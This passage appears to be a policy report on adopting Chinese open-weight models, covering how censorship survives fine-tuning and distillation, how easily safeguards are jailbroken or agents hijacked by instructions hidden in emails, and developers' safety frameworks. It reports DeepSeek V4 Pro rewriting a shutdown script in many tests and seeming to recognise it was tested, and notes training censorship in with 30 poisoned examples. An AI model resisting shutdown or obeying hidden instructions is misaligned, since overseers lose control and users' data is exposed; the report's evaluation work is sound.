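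The first study mostly covers fine-tuned Chinese models, and the second covers American models trained on the outputs of Chinese ones. A middle power could take either approach, use a Chinese developer's app, or run the Chinese weights unchanged.

### The app and the unmodified weights

A developer's app is usually stricter than the downloaded weights because the company adds filters. Naseh and colleagues asked a downloaded copy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored. It clearly refused only 13, but Alibaba's chat site was much stricter with the same model.

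Kimi K2 Thinking was a partial exception. Colville and colleagues compared the bare weights with the chatbot on Moonshot's international website, which can search the web. The bare weights repeated the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The chatbot gave balanced answers to some of the same questions and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On other questions, it began to answer from foreign sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal, probably because of a filter. A ministry that downloads the weights to avoid the filter could therefore get a more slanted model, unless it connects the model to good sources.

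Exposure to censorship also depends on the task. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate articles that Chinese censors had deleted, they saw no sign of censorship. An agency therefore probably runs less risk if it uses a local copy to summarise documents than if it lets the public ask the model questions.

### Fine-tuning for a language or a task

Fine-tuning a Chinese model on Japanese business documents can greatly improve its Japanese while leaving its answers on political subjects almost unchanged. The documents contain nothing that would correct an answer about Xinjiang, for example. Training on them may still change that answer, because the same weights affect many subjects, but there is no particular reason to expect a more accurate one.

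Colville and colleagues found several derivatives that fit this account. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded their report for the China Media Project, though the authors alone are responsible for its conclusions. They tested Chinese originals and derivatives from ten companies and concluded that none was completely free of official Chinese guidance.

ABEJA built one derivative, a small Japanese model, on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it eventually answered in Chinese, listing the allegations alongside Beijing's denials. One answer included the statements that Alibaba Cloud had developed the model and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Its answers about the disputed Senkaku Islands depended on whether the question also included their Chinese name, Diaoyu. When it did, the model answered with the claim that the islands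 had belonged to China since ancient times.

Another was NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, which the Malaysian company Zetrix AI built on DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek's help. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI answered that Taiwan had always been part of China. The retraining seems to have hidden the old behaviour without removing it. In Malay, NurAI refused to recommend any Uyghur cultural exchange programmes and warned of possible security implications.

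The effects varied by language. NurAI answered some sensitive questions with official Chinese positions in English but cited Western news reports in Malay and Indonesian. A version of Singapore's SEA-LION built on Qwen3 also repeated propaganda in only some languages. A developer who tested only in English could therefore miss a problem in Malay or find one that Malay speakers would rarely encounter.

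These examples show that a slant can survive fine-tuning, but not how often. The authors judged the answers themselves, repeating a question three times if they doubted the first answer, and reported no rates. They also counted "soft propaganda", such as playing down criticism or dwelling on China's achievements, which is harder to identify than a slogan. None of the ten companies was completely free of guided answers, but one such answer was enough to fail, so this result is weak evidence of how slanted their models were overall.

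Some slanted answers may not come from the Chinese base model. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all 11 models tested, including American ones, leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English. ABEJA's model named Alibaba as its developer, which is good evidence of inheritance, but a pro-Beijing answer in Chinese from another derivative might reflect the Chinese-language text that most large models learn from. Researchers could test how much the base matters by putting the same questions to the Qwen, Llama and Gemma versions of SEA-LION.

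Fine-tuning removes censorship more effectively when the developer designs it for that purpose. The American search company Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that R1 censored and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them. Naseh and colleagues found that the retrained model, R1-1776, censored none of their 10,030 questions.

But R1-1776's answers were not always accurate. Naseh and colleagues compared its answers to 600 of the questions with answers they had obtained from the original R1 by bypassing its censorship. One AI judge rated the original's answers more accurate in 62.5 per cent of cases, and another in 58 per cent. R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin, for example, as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The researchers had an interest in the result because they were comparing Perplexity's method with their own, but their comparison still shows that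 a retrained model can answer every question and get some of them wrong.

### Distillation into another model

CTGT used finance problems to train OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. The company's founder, Cyril Gorlla, explained the test in a post on the forum Hacker News, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one about China and a similar one about another country. For example, it paired the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine.

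Four AI models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored the answers from 0 to 100. Their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (0.948). On the core political pairs, the DeepSeek teacher's scores for China and for other countries differed by about 45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of the gap for the American model it started from. For instance, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a student answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

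Several commenters objected that the result was obvious, because the training data contained nothing about sensitive Chinese subjects. One quoted CTGT's write-up, which listed only 220 training prompts. Gorlla replied that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that the aim was to find out whether censorship could pass through unrelated material.

There was some reason to suspect that censorship would pass from a teacher model to its student. In subliminal learning, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that do not mention it. In one experiment that commenters cited, a student came to like owls after training on number sequences from a teacher that liked them, but this happened only between models from the same family. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that there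 is qualitative evidence for subliminal learning but that nobody had systematically measured the size of the effect. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS are unrelated, so CTGT tested a pairing in which such a transfer was unlikely. It plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next.

CTGT also has a commercial interest, because it sells customised, distilled models to businesses. It says these don't use Chinese models, but evidence that distillation is safe would help anyone who sells distilled models.

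Naseh and colleagues tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled on a much larger scale, by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. The distilled models censored at most 0.3 per cent of the questions that R1 had censored. Four of the six were based on Qwen, so in this case very little open censorship carried over even when both the teacher and the base model were Chinese.

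The researchers then deliberately added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for reasoning. A small Qwen model trained on the combined set censored its answers to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its scores on maths and science tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the censorship.

Together, these results suggest that whether censorship survives depends heavily on the subject matter of the training data. A bank that distils DeepSeek's answers to accounting problems probably runs little risk of importing its censorship, but a government that uses DeepSeek to write thousands of general-knowledge answers for a national chatbot might import its account of Taiwan. Albergotti writes that CTGT's findings undercut the US government's worry that Chinese models spread Chinese political ideas. The findings do undercut that worry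 for narrow distillation into an American model, but they do not cover the national chatbot or a fine-tuned copy of Qwen.

American models may also have learned from Chinese ones. The documentation for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt lists training data produced with Chinese models. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked the model whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. It gave "yes" a probability of 91 per cent when the question was in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but 6 per cent in Taiwan's traditional characters and 3 per cent in English. The data produced with Chinese models may have caused this difference, but so may ordinary web pages. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters.

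### Whether the two findings conflict

| | Colville and colleagues | CTGT |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Chinese originals and derivatives from ten companies | American GPT-OSS trained on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Training by the new developer | Varied, including Japanese text and advice on Islamic law | Finance problems without China-sensitive content |
| Test | Political questions in several languages, repeated when in doubt | 152 pairs of prompts about China and other countries |
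| Judges | The authors | Four AI models, checked against 96 human scores |
| Result | No company's models completely free of official guidance | Students within one point of their American base |
| Main limits | No rates; broad definition of propaganda | One teacher and one family of students; narrow training data |

The two findings are compatible, because in both cases training on a narrow subject left the model's political answers close to those of the model it started from. ABEJA's model started from Qwen and kept some of Qwen's political answers, while CTGT's started from GPT-OSS, an American model, and kept that model's answers. If this pattern is general, a middle power that wants to avoid Chinese censorship should worry more about which model it starts from than about which model's answers it uses to teach a specialised skill.

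Comparing Abu Dhabi's two versions of K2 Think could test whether a model's slant on China comes mainly from its starting weights, since only the first version started from Qwen's. If it does, the second version should be less slanted, even though it was trained on some of Qwen's mathematical solutions. Results from the Qwen version of SEA-LION v4.5 would be harder to interpret, because its base and its teacher were both Qwen models and a slant could have come from either.

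### Versions released as uncensored

Volunteers modify many Chinese models so that they no longer refuse requests, then publish the modified versions. Ko tested one such version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next against the original. The original refused 23 of 27 requests about the events of 1989, and the modified version refused none.

The uncensored version also became better at separating fact from denial. The original was about equally likely to agree that the army had fired on civilians in 1989 and that it had not, while the uncensored version was clearly more likely to agree that it had. Yet it still used official Chinese terms for the events, and its answers on Taiwan changed less. The probability that it would affirm that Taiwan was part of the People's Republic fell from 90 to 80 per cent in English and from 100 to 98 per cent in simplified Chinese.

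Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, has a stake in how models describe Taiwan, but control questions about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no comparable problem. The answers depended heavily on wording. When Ko called the island "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the uncensored model's probability of agreeing in English fell to 9 per cent. Both versions were heavily compressed to fit on one graphics card, so the full-sized model might answer differently.

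A model's answers can be slanted even if it has no rule to refuse questions. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that training on state-censored text makes a model's output more likely to agree with the state. Removing the refusals does not add facts that were missing from the training text.

Compression can bring back censorship that outside developers had removed from models, according to research cited by Colville and colleagues. Organisations with few chips have the most reason to use compressed models, so they should test the compressed version they intend to run, even if the developer has tested the full one.

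Standing instructions can change some answers without any retraining. Ko gave the uncensored Qwen four sentences that described Taiwan as a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction. Answers were scored from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's. The model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 in English and from −0.15 to 0.95 in simplified Chinese. As Ko points out, the instructions contained the answers to the test, and the opposite instructions would presumably work too. Such instructions would help only an adopter that already knew which answers were slanted.

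### Why adopters may not check

Colville and colleagues think most developers lack the time, money and knowledge of China to remove the slant. Many also test too narrowly. A popular small version of Qwen2.5 discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages but followed the party line on human rights in Tibet. Someone who asked only about Tiananmen could wrongly conclude that the model was uncensored.

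Some adopters may not know that they are using a Chinese model, because permissive licences let developers rename a derivative without prominently naming its base. European law may also discourage retraining. According to Colville and colleagues, a company that substantially retrains or rebrands a model can take on the EU AI Act's heavier duties for providers, while one that only deploys it has fewer duties. They recommend that the law require companies to disclose the base model.

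Reputation gives some companies a reason to look into a model's origin. Critics attacked the coding company Cursor in March 2026 for building on a Kimi model. Gorlla says banks and other regulated firms hesitate to use Chinese models partly because censorship might distort their analysis of topics such as risks in China's property market. But a worried company can avoid Chinese models without anyone finding out whether a particular derivative is slanted.

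A basic check would not be expensive. CTGT has published its prompts and scoring code, and a ministry could translate the prompts and add questions about its country's borders and politics. It would have to repeat the test after each update and try several wordings, since a stray apostrophe changed NurAI's answer. Lack of motivation is probably a bigger obstacle than cost, since many adopters never ask their models about China.

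### Governments that keep or redirect the censorship

Some governments may prefer a model that avoids political criticism, and local developers can adapt one to local limits. Colville and colleagues report that in early 2025, models that Indian companies had built on DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. When users asked the chatbot NurAI how to protect their rights as LGBT people, it replied that such actions were not permissible in Islam. Its answer about who owned a territory claimed by China, Malaysia and Indonesia depended on the language of the question.

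The first K2 Think, from Abu Dhabi, gave the facts about abuses in Yemeni prisons run by the United Arab Emirates when it answered in English. Its Arabic answer called the same information unreliable and included the Emirati government's denial of wrongdoing. This difference could come from the Arabic text that Qwen had learned from rather than from deliberate censorship, since K2 Think's developers had trained it mainly on problems with checkable answers. NurAI's religious advice is better evidence of intent, because Zetrix designed the chatbot to follow Islamic law and gave it separate settings for Malaysian and Indonesian users.

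American models can also suit a government that dislikes criticism. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write political criticism. DeepSeek was the only Chinese company. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, including Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and 14 per cent of requests about freer countries. Results varied widely between models. The board ran the tests from Australia, where those restrictive laws do not apply.

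The experiment with 30 added answers about Taiwan also suggests that a government could train new censorship into a model with few examples. It used a Qwen model, but the method doesn't seem to require Chinese weights. A government could probably use the same method on Llama to silence criticism of its own leaders. If Indian models built on Llama also refused questions about Modi, that would suggest that local developers, not DeepSeek, were responsible for the refusals.

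## Safeguards against misuse and developers' safety practices

DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre but would help a user plan an online scam. It was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, yet it complied with almost every malicious request once the testers used a common way around its safeguards. Chinese regulation may help explain this. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a conference in Shanghai, says the authorities focus on whether AI output follows state content rules, rather than on catastrophic misuse.

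Weak safeguards create two dangers. In misuse, a user asks the model for help with a crime or an attack, usually against someone else. In agent hijacking, the user is honest, but an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads, and the agent carries them out. The model a country's institutions adopt affects the risk of hijacking much more than the risk of misuse. A criminal in Jakarta can download DeepSeek's weights no matter which model the Indonesian government uses, but a ministry that lets an easily hijacked agent read its mail puts its own files at risk.

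### DeepSeek in 2025

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. One test used a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. NIST reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* adds that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

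Agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow hostile instructions. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. NIST's announcement gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, so the practical danger is hard to judge. DeepSeek's agents would have followed about 12 per cent of the hostile instructions if the American rate was 1 per cent, but about 60 per cent if it was 5 per cent.

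Censorship and security problems may be linked. Just Security cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive. A programmer could encounter this without asking about politics, for example when writing software for a Tibetan charity.

### Chinese models tested in 2026

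In July 2026, CAISI found more mixed results for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI inferred that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when a request doesn't sound malicious. Such requests are hard for any developer to handle, because security researchers also write attacks to show that a flaw needs fixing.

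In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones. CAISI scored how often the model complied and how much detail it gave. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the scores don't measure how much a would-be attacker could learn.

GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked. An automated system that devised new attacks for each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, though fewer than against closed American ones. The large gap CAISI measured for DeepSeek in 2025 therefore doesn't hold for every Chinese model.

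Moonshot's Kimi K3 resembled GLM-5.2 on the longer hacking tasks. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks or break into simulated networks, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot may have tightened its safeguards since then. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Kimi was curbing cyber offence. There seem to be no published misuse tests of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

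### The objection that CAISI works for a rival

CAISI belongs to the US department that restricts chip exports to China, so it has the same stake in its misuse tests as in its censorship tests. Its setup also affects the results, because it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without extra filters but tested the American models' safeguards with their companies' filters switched on. This is a fair comparison of what a ministry would get from self-hosting and from an American service, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model. A filter on OpenAI's servers can block a request that the model itself would have answered.

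Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions, however. A major think tank with ties to the Chinese state found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, also tracks the risks of different model families over time. In its results, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose sharply and then fell.

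DeepSeek paid for one of the most useful tests, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026), which compared an updated V4 Pro with its predecessor and three other models. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no say over the findings. Concordia AI found the new version substantially safer than its predecessor, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk, when testers attacked its safeguards. Adding guardrails, which are filters around the model, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

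The model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12 per cent with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Another Chinese safety group had found in October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, though its controls were stronger than those of earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

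The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt CAISI's comparisons between countries, but not its basic finding that the safeguards in many Chinese models are easy to defeat.

### Why capability matters

Weak safeguards do more harm when a model is capable of dangerous work. In April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. It solved an estimated 32 per cent of hard hacking challenges, compared with 46 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would have helped an attacker much more, but only if the attacker got past OpenAI's safeguards.

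Kimi K3 was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 but worse than the strongest American models. UK AISI and CAISI had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven of ten. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never produced an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models did in about 20 cases.

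The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run bank would be a harder target. They called the assessment preliminary because they could run only some of their tests.

The American scores come from versions that the public cannot use, with the companies' outer filters switched off. But anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3 much as the institutes did. A weaker open model may therefore give an attacker more practical help than a stronger closed one. The danger also grows as open models improve, even if their safeguards stay the same.

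### American open-weight models

Some of the contrast between DeepSeek and American models is between open and closed models. Comparing DeepSeek's model with gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, helps to separate the two differences, although NIST's announcement of the 2025 results gives no figure for gpt-oss alone. If the 8 per cent was a simple average of all four American models, gpt-oss responded to at most 32 per cent of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused everything. That would be about a third of R1-0528's rate. Openness alone would then not explain DeepSeek's result, and a likelier reason is that DeepSeek had trained its model less thoroughly to refuse.

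The developer's nationality makes little difference when someone with the weights tries to remove the safeguards. gpt-oss was also not clearly worse at hacking than Chinese models of its time. In CAISI's late 2025 figures, it scored 49.5 per cent on one hacking test, while Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40 per cent. On another, it scored 42.2 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for Kimi and 36.7 per cent for DeepSeek.

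### What developers publish before release

Chinese companies publish few safety results. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models (3.6 per cent), and only nine of those had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The total probably includes many small models and minor variants, which developers have less reason to test separately. Companies may also have tested models without publishing the results. Digitimes cites a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of serious risks by September 2025.

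The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ranked highest. At the time, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks a company tests for and what it does if a model is dangerous. DeepSeek failed, as did xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. Alibaba and Z.ai ranked above xAI.

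The grades partly reflect companies' willingness to share information. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute acknowledged in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that it scores companies on self-governance and disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulated AI, so its companies relied less on voluntary rules.

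American companies publish more, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a dangerous threshold. The institute's reviewers found that American frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

Some people at the Shanghai conference argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe because they leave companies with less computing power for testing. That is plausible for large tests, and it would be an unintended side effect of the controls. But a shortage of computing power does not explain why companies keep the results of finished tests private, since publishing them needs no chips.

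### Chinese commitments and national frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries signed voluntary commitments to identify dangerous capabilities in advance and plan what to do if a model reached them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That December, Chinese companies made their own promises through a state research institute, on matters such as safety testing and transparency. Chinese companies repeated these promises in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing the most serious risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide, and none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

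The second round took place under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) regard this network as pivotal to how China governs the most advanced AI. That same month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with two kinds of threshold. Models that cross a yellow line need stronger protection and controlled deployment, and those that cross a red line should not go ahead.

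Chinese standards bodies have written more practical documents. Guidelines from September 2025 explain how to classify and respond to AI security incidents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu helped draft a safety standard for generative AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated. A national AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, assigns responsibilities to developers, service providers and users in important sectors.

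Chinese officials seem to be widening their attention beyond political content. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of its use in biology. It also reported a staged release of GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance. These reports support the view that Chinese safety work is growing, though new departments and documents are only indirect evidence that the models have become safer.

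### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on serious risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones in each area and place it in one of three tiers.

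| Tier | Dangerous capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

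DeepSeek will test every model it plans to release openly, and will do so without the filters it uses on its own service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Adopters may also run the model without those filters. The company will approve online access and open release separately, so it could offer a model through its app while withholding the weights.

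The tiers depend on what other companies have already released. If Moonshot released an open model that was better at hacking, DeepSeek could release one nearly as good after only standard checks. The reasoning is presumably that a second model adds little danger when attackers can already download a stronger one. But if every developer followed this rule, the least cautious company would set the standard for all. Concordia AI found the updated V4 Pro less dangerous than the best open models in every area it tested, so that version would probably have been in L1.

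DeepSeek's risk management policy relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of the riskiest models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee's members come from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The committee's independence will matter most when DeepSeek wants to release a model that the safety team considers too dangerous.

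### What the operator takes on

When a hospital uses a closed American model, the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, block accounts and fix faults on its own servers. If the hospital runs DeepSeek's weights instead, the hospital or its contractor is responsible for these jobs.

A hospital that operates a model needs filters for requests and answers, tested in the languages its patients and staff use. It also needs records of what the model does and someone to check them. Limited permissions are especially important for an agent that reads email, because a hostile instruction in an email can do less damage if the agent needs a person's approval to send messages or open patients' files. The hospital also needs an incident plan that names who can switch the system off, who investigates and whom to notify.

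Keeping a model updated takes continuing work from its operator. A developer may release a safer version, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, but the old one keeps running until the operator tests the new one and switches. Developers of derivative models may leave even more of the work to the operator, as AI Singapore does with safety training for its newest Qwen-based model.

A customer who rents a Chinese model from an American cloud company may still be responsible for evaluating its safety. Just Security quotes Microsoft's documentation, which says models the company doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer. These include Chinese open-weight models. Customers should therefore ask which filters the host has switched on and who responds to an attack.

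These duties would be the same for an operator of a non-Chinese model such as gpt-oss. But if a model is easy to hijack or jailbreak, the operator's own safeguards have to stop more attacks. Filters are often AI models themselves and need computing power, so an organisation short of chips may be tempted to run the main model without them.

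## Whether Chinese rules and influence travel with the models

"Chinese norms" can mean a model's default behaviour, such as how it answers a question about Taiwan; developers' usual practices, such as which tests they run before a release; or states' laws and positions in international negotiations. A country could pick up the behaviour without the practices or the laws, so each needs its own evidence.

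### Behaviour, practices and laws

The strongest evidence that Chinese influence travels with the models concerns their default behaviour. This behaviour is encoded in the weights and often persists when a model is retrained for another purpose. A user in Kuala Lumpur who gets the Chinese government's position on Taiwan from a model built on DeepSeek is exposed to some Chinese influence, regardless of Malaysian law.

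There is hardly any evidence that developers' practices spread in the same way. If they did, teams that build on Qwen should test less before release than similar teams that build on Llama or Gemma, but nobody seems to have compared them. AI Singapore left safety training for its newest Qwen-based model to whoever deploys it, but a small team might do that with any base model. The clearest case of a practice spreading is commercial and happened inside China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host its largest models.

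Some Chinese scholars expect Chinese rules to spread with the models. Cheung and Wang quote a June 2026 article by Zhang Huibin, a law professor, who calls this "using technology to carry rules" and predicts that countries offered strong open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". The article is good evidence that people in China hope for this effect, but not that any country has changed a law.

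An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, proposes a more concrete mechanism. Chinese companies must register their chatbots with the state, so they build its content standards into their models, and those standards then shape AI systems wherever people deploy the models. Chinese law can therefore affect the answers that a Chinese model such as Qwen gives in Indonesia, but Indonesia does not adopt China's registration system by using the model.

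A government that copied the Chinese approach might require companies to pass an audit of their chatbots' political answers before launch. To link such a rule to Chinese models, researchers would have to show that the use of those models came first and contributed to the decision, since a government that already censors its press has its own reasons for the rule. No published case seems to meet that standard.

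### Where the telecoms comparison holds and fails

Critics of chip limits often cite Huawei's success in mobile networks. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) develops the comparison furthest and also explains where it does not hold. According to Sharma, Chinese state credit let poorer countries buy network equipment on terms no profit-seeking company could match. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a Huawei backdoor for state espionage. China gained influence because buyers became dependent on Huawei.

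Ethiopia is Sharma's main example. In 2006 ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, offered the country $1.5 billion in credit for a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But by awarding huge contracts without competition, Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to win some back.

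Leaving a supplier can be expensive even for a rich country. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, then had to add another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

Sharma argues that free weights now draw customers to the paid products around them, as cheap equipment once did. Alibaba's cloud business earns money from people who run Qwen, and Moonshot's API revenue reportedly tripled after it released Kimi K3. Huawei launched an Arabic language model along with a new cloud region in Egypt, and it plans to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa. Chinese companies are also adapting models and chips to each other. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a data format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on their hardware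 the day it came out in spring 2026.

The comparison fails for the weights, as Sharma accepts. A ministry can copy them, keep them for good and run them on other hardware, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Replacing the model can also be cheap. Renting the chips for the main stage of training Uganda's larger Sunflower model would probably cost a few hundred dollars, and Sunbird can reuse its collection of Ugandan texts with any base model. Testing the replacement and adjusting the software around it would cost more, but far less than replacing a country's radio masts.

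The comparison works better for services. If a government hired Zhipu to build the "sovereign AI agents" the company advertises to Belt and Road countries, and kept its data in Huawei's cloud, it would have contracts, software and trained staff tied to those suppliers. It could end up in a position like Ethiopia's, even if the underlying model were free.

So far, there is more evidence that Chinese companies are trying to lead customers from free models to paid products than that customers are following. Moonshot's rising revenue shows that K3 attracted paying users, but not that they began by downloading it. Indonesia's GoTo uses Alibaba's cloud with a model built on American weights, and American data centres sell access to DeepSeek. Sharma also describes the dependence as shallow today, because a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter has not yet committed to a Chinese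 one. The warning sign would be Southeast Asian projects no longer mixing Chinese and American base models because their tools and engineers' skills had come to suit only one.

### Openness and control in Xi Jinping's speech

Sharma thinks adopters depend less on the weights they have than on the next release, which China can withhold. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping, China's leader, said China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. But he also asked for security and controllability, and for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", as CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) quotes him.

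Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the speech reflects a tension that Beijing has not yet resolved. The phrase about open source comes from a 2017 plan, written before today's language models. The speech pairs openness with control, following a formula Xi has used since 2014 in which development and security depend on each other. Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release.

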